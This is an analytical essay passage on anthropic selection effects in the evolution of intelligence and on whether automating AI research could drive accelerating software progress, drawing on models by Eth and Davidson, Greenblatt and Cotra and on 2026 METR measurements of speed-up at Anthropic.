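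### Only successful planets have observers

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is little evidence about how hard it was to evolve, which is another problem for all arguments from our own origins. Even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it was lives on a planet where it evolved.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in 2012. They examined the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too, and found that its strength depends partly on an unresolved question about how to reason from our own existence.

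Suppose there are a million suitable planets, and intelligence appears on 10,000 of them if it evolves easily but on only one if evolving it is very hard. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. We would then expect to find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life in either case, so our existence doesn't help us decide how easily intelligence evolves. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories that predict more observers. If each planet with intelligent life has about the same number of observers, our existence then favours easy evolution by 10,000 to 1.

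That would rescue the argument from evolution, but the self-indication assumption has odd consequences. For example, it would make us nearly certain, even without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains a huge number of observers.

The timing of events on Earth gives some information that depends less on this dispute. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter considered evolutionary steps so unlikely that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread evenly across the habitable period, no matter how hard each one is. If one step normally takes 10 billion years and another takes 100 billion, their average waiting times on a successful planet are almost the same.

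Yudkowsky argues that returns can't have fallen steeply, because later improvements in hominin intelligence did not take longer and longer. But if the steps were extremely unlikely, the observed times would look similar even if the later steps were far harder.

But there can't have been many such steps in hominin evolution. If Earth stays habitable for a total of 5.5 billion years and intelligence needs five extremely unlikely steps, the average gap between steps would be about 900 million years, and the chance that any particular gap is 7 million years or less would be about 0.6 per cent. One such step among hominins is still possible, perhaps one that made language or accurate copying work, but two or more would be very unlikely.

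The gradual growth of brains is less affected. It probably came from many small genetic changes, and Du and colleagues estimate that ordinary selection was more than strong enough to produce it. A change that would normally take a few million years does not need extraordinary luck on a planet that stays habitable for billions.

Even so, our lineage may have developed advanced intelligence unusually fast, because the first species able to ask about its origins comes from the fastest lineage. Suppose 100 lineages each have a constant chance of developing advanced intelligence, with an average wait of 500 million years. The first will succeed after about 5 million years on average. If its members took their own history as typical, they would think the process was 100 times as fast as it usually is.

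The safest evidence comes from events that our existence did not depend on. Shulman and Bostrom looked at abilities like ours that evolved separately in other animals. Octopuses, for example, learn well and solve problems, although their lineage split from ours more than 500 million years ago, when nervous systems were much simpler. People would have existed to study this question even if octopuses had not become clever.

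The best evidence of this kind among hominins is the separate brain growth that Tattersall and colleagues see in several lineages of *Homo*, at most one of which led to us. However, these lineages shared an ancestor that already made tools, so they would all have inherited the result of any lucky step before they split. The small brains of *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* show that growth was not inevitable even after the split. Only one lineage went on to develop farming and industry, so we have no independent case to check how likely that last stage was.

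### When can AI research keep speeding itself up?

Researchers can study self-improvement in AI without relying on human evolution. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and improved their software without more computer chips. Better AI would do more research, but the remaining improvements would get harder to find. Progress would speed up only if the extra research more than made up for the extra difficulty.

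The reinvestment equation for intelligence also applies here. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Doubling efficiency means getting the same results from half the computing power. If AI does all the research, and doubling its software efficiency doubles how fast it does that research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

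The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 12 months.

| Value of r | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r could be above 1. The table shows that an r of 0.8 leads to a slowdown and an r of 1.2 to a runaway speed-up, but the difference between these values is small compared with the uncertainty in most historical estimates of research effort.

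Two bottlenecks could slow AI progress. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. If AI can think of ideas a hundred times as fast but can't test them any faster, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on the problem of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the formula:

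pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and labour includes work by people and AI. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent.

If better software increases the amount of AI labour but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, a runaway speed-up then requires r to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. But better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If it halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and r again only needs to be above 1.

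Eth and Davidson think workarounds like this could keep the feedback going despite both bottlenecks. How well these workarounds perform depends on how much developers can learn from small experiments. Some ideas work on a small model but fail on a large one, so the true threshold for r is probably between 1 and 1.8 if Greenblatt's exponents are right.

### Speed-ups measured in 2026

AI already does enough of the work of AI research to have a measurable effect, though it does not yet do all of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a chance of under 4 per cent that such a large speed-up would happen by November 2026.

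Their estimate comes from a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that models had recently been improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, as measured by an index that combines many tests of ability.

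The team tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Adding that to the starting pace of 1 gives the figure of 1.7.

These numbers are very uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check it.

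As with hominin skulls, a few extra points near the end of the AI series make a large difference to whether progress looks like a step or a smooth acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Adding unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace look much more likely.

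Making progress twice as fast requires much more than doubling the amount of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each contributed half of the old pace and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
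2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure. Both numbers are rough, and self-reports can be too optimistic. If they are about right, AI research has steeply diminishing returns to labour but has sped up anyway, because AI has added labour so quickly.

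Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the acceleration. As AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if research computing power stays the same, but three times as much if computing power also triples. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50 per cent.

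METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. A speed-up that depends on buying more chips could slow down when money, electricity or chip factories run short, because AI can't simply copy itself more chips. But a company may buy more chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, and the extra computing power would then be partly a result of the feedback loop.

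METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers have to take this conclusion largely on trust. Other developers are also trying to measure the speedup. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its researchers use coding agents, how many experiments they run and how fast its models improve. OpenAI describes the agents' performance as uneven.

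Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team working without AI:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
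| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The full model gives later dates if it also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because that makes the recent growth look less steep than in most of its simulations.

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they rely heavily on data from one company, so the four methods are less independent than they appear. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculations may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that correcting them would change their main conclusion.

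In 2018, AI Impacts pointed out that feedback loops are common but rarely become fast enough to dominate anything, and asked for quantitative evidence that AI would be an exception. The measurements provide part of that evidence, because they suggest that the loop exists and has a large effect. It is less clear that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, because the data cover about a year in which people, chips and spending all contributed. A one-off doubling of the pace would at first look much like the start of a runaway process.

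### What the human case still adds

The fossil record covers a much longer period than these measurements, and a much larger change in ability than any one company has recorded in a year, so it is still useful evidence against extremely steep diminishing returns between chimpanzee and human intelligence. But AI systems already do some of the work of human researchers, so the most urgent question is how hard it will be to go beyond the human level. No hominin did that, and we can't use the fossil record to estimate r for AI software.

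The growth of populations and shared knowledge may be a better guide to AI than the growth of brains. A company with enough chips can run many copies of the same model, much as a growing population added more people with the same kind of brain. Copies could also share discoveries more accurately than people do.

But the numbers don't carry over directly. In Kremer's model of population and technology, ten times as many people make technology improve ten times as fast. Cotra's estimates imply that about ten times as much research labour has only doubled the overall pace of AI progress. The comparison is rough, because Kremer's data cover a million years, which gave people plenty of time to test their inventions, while AI researchers have had about a year and still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.
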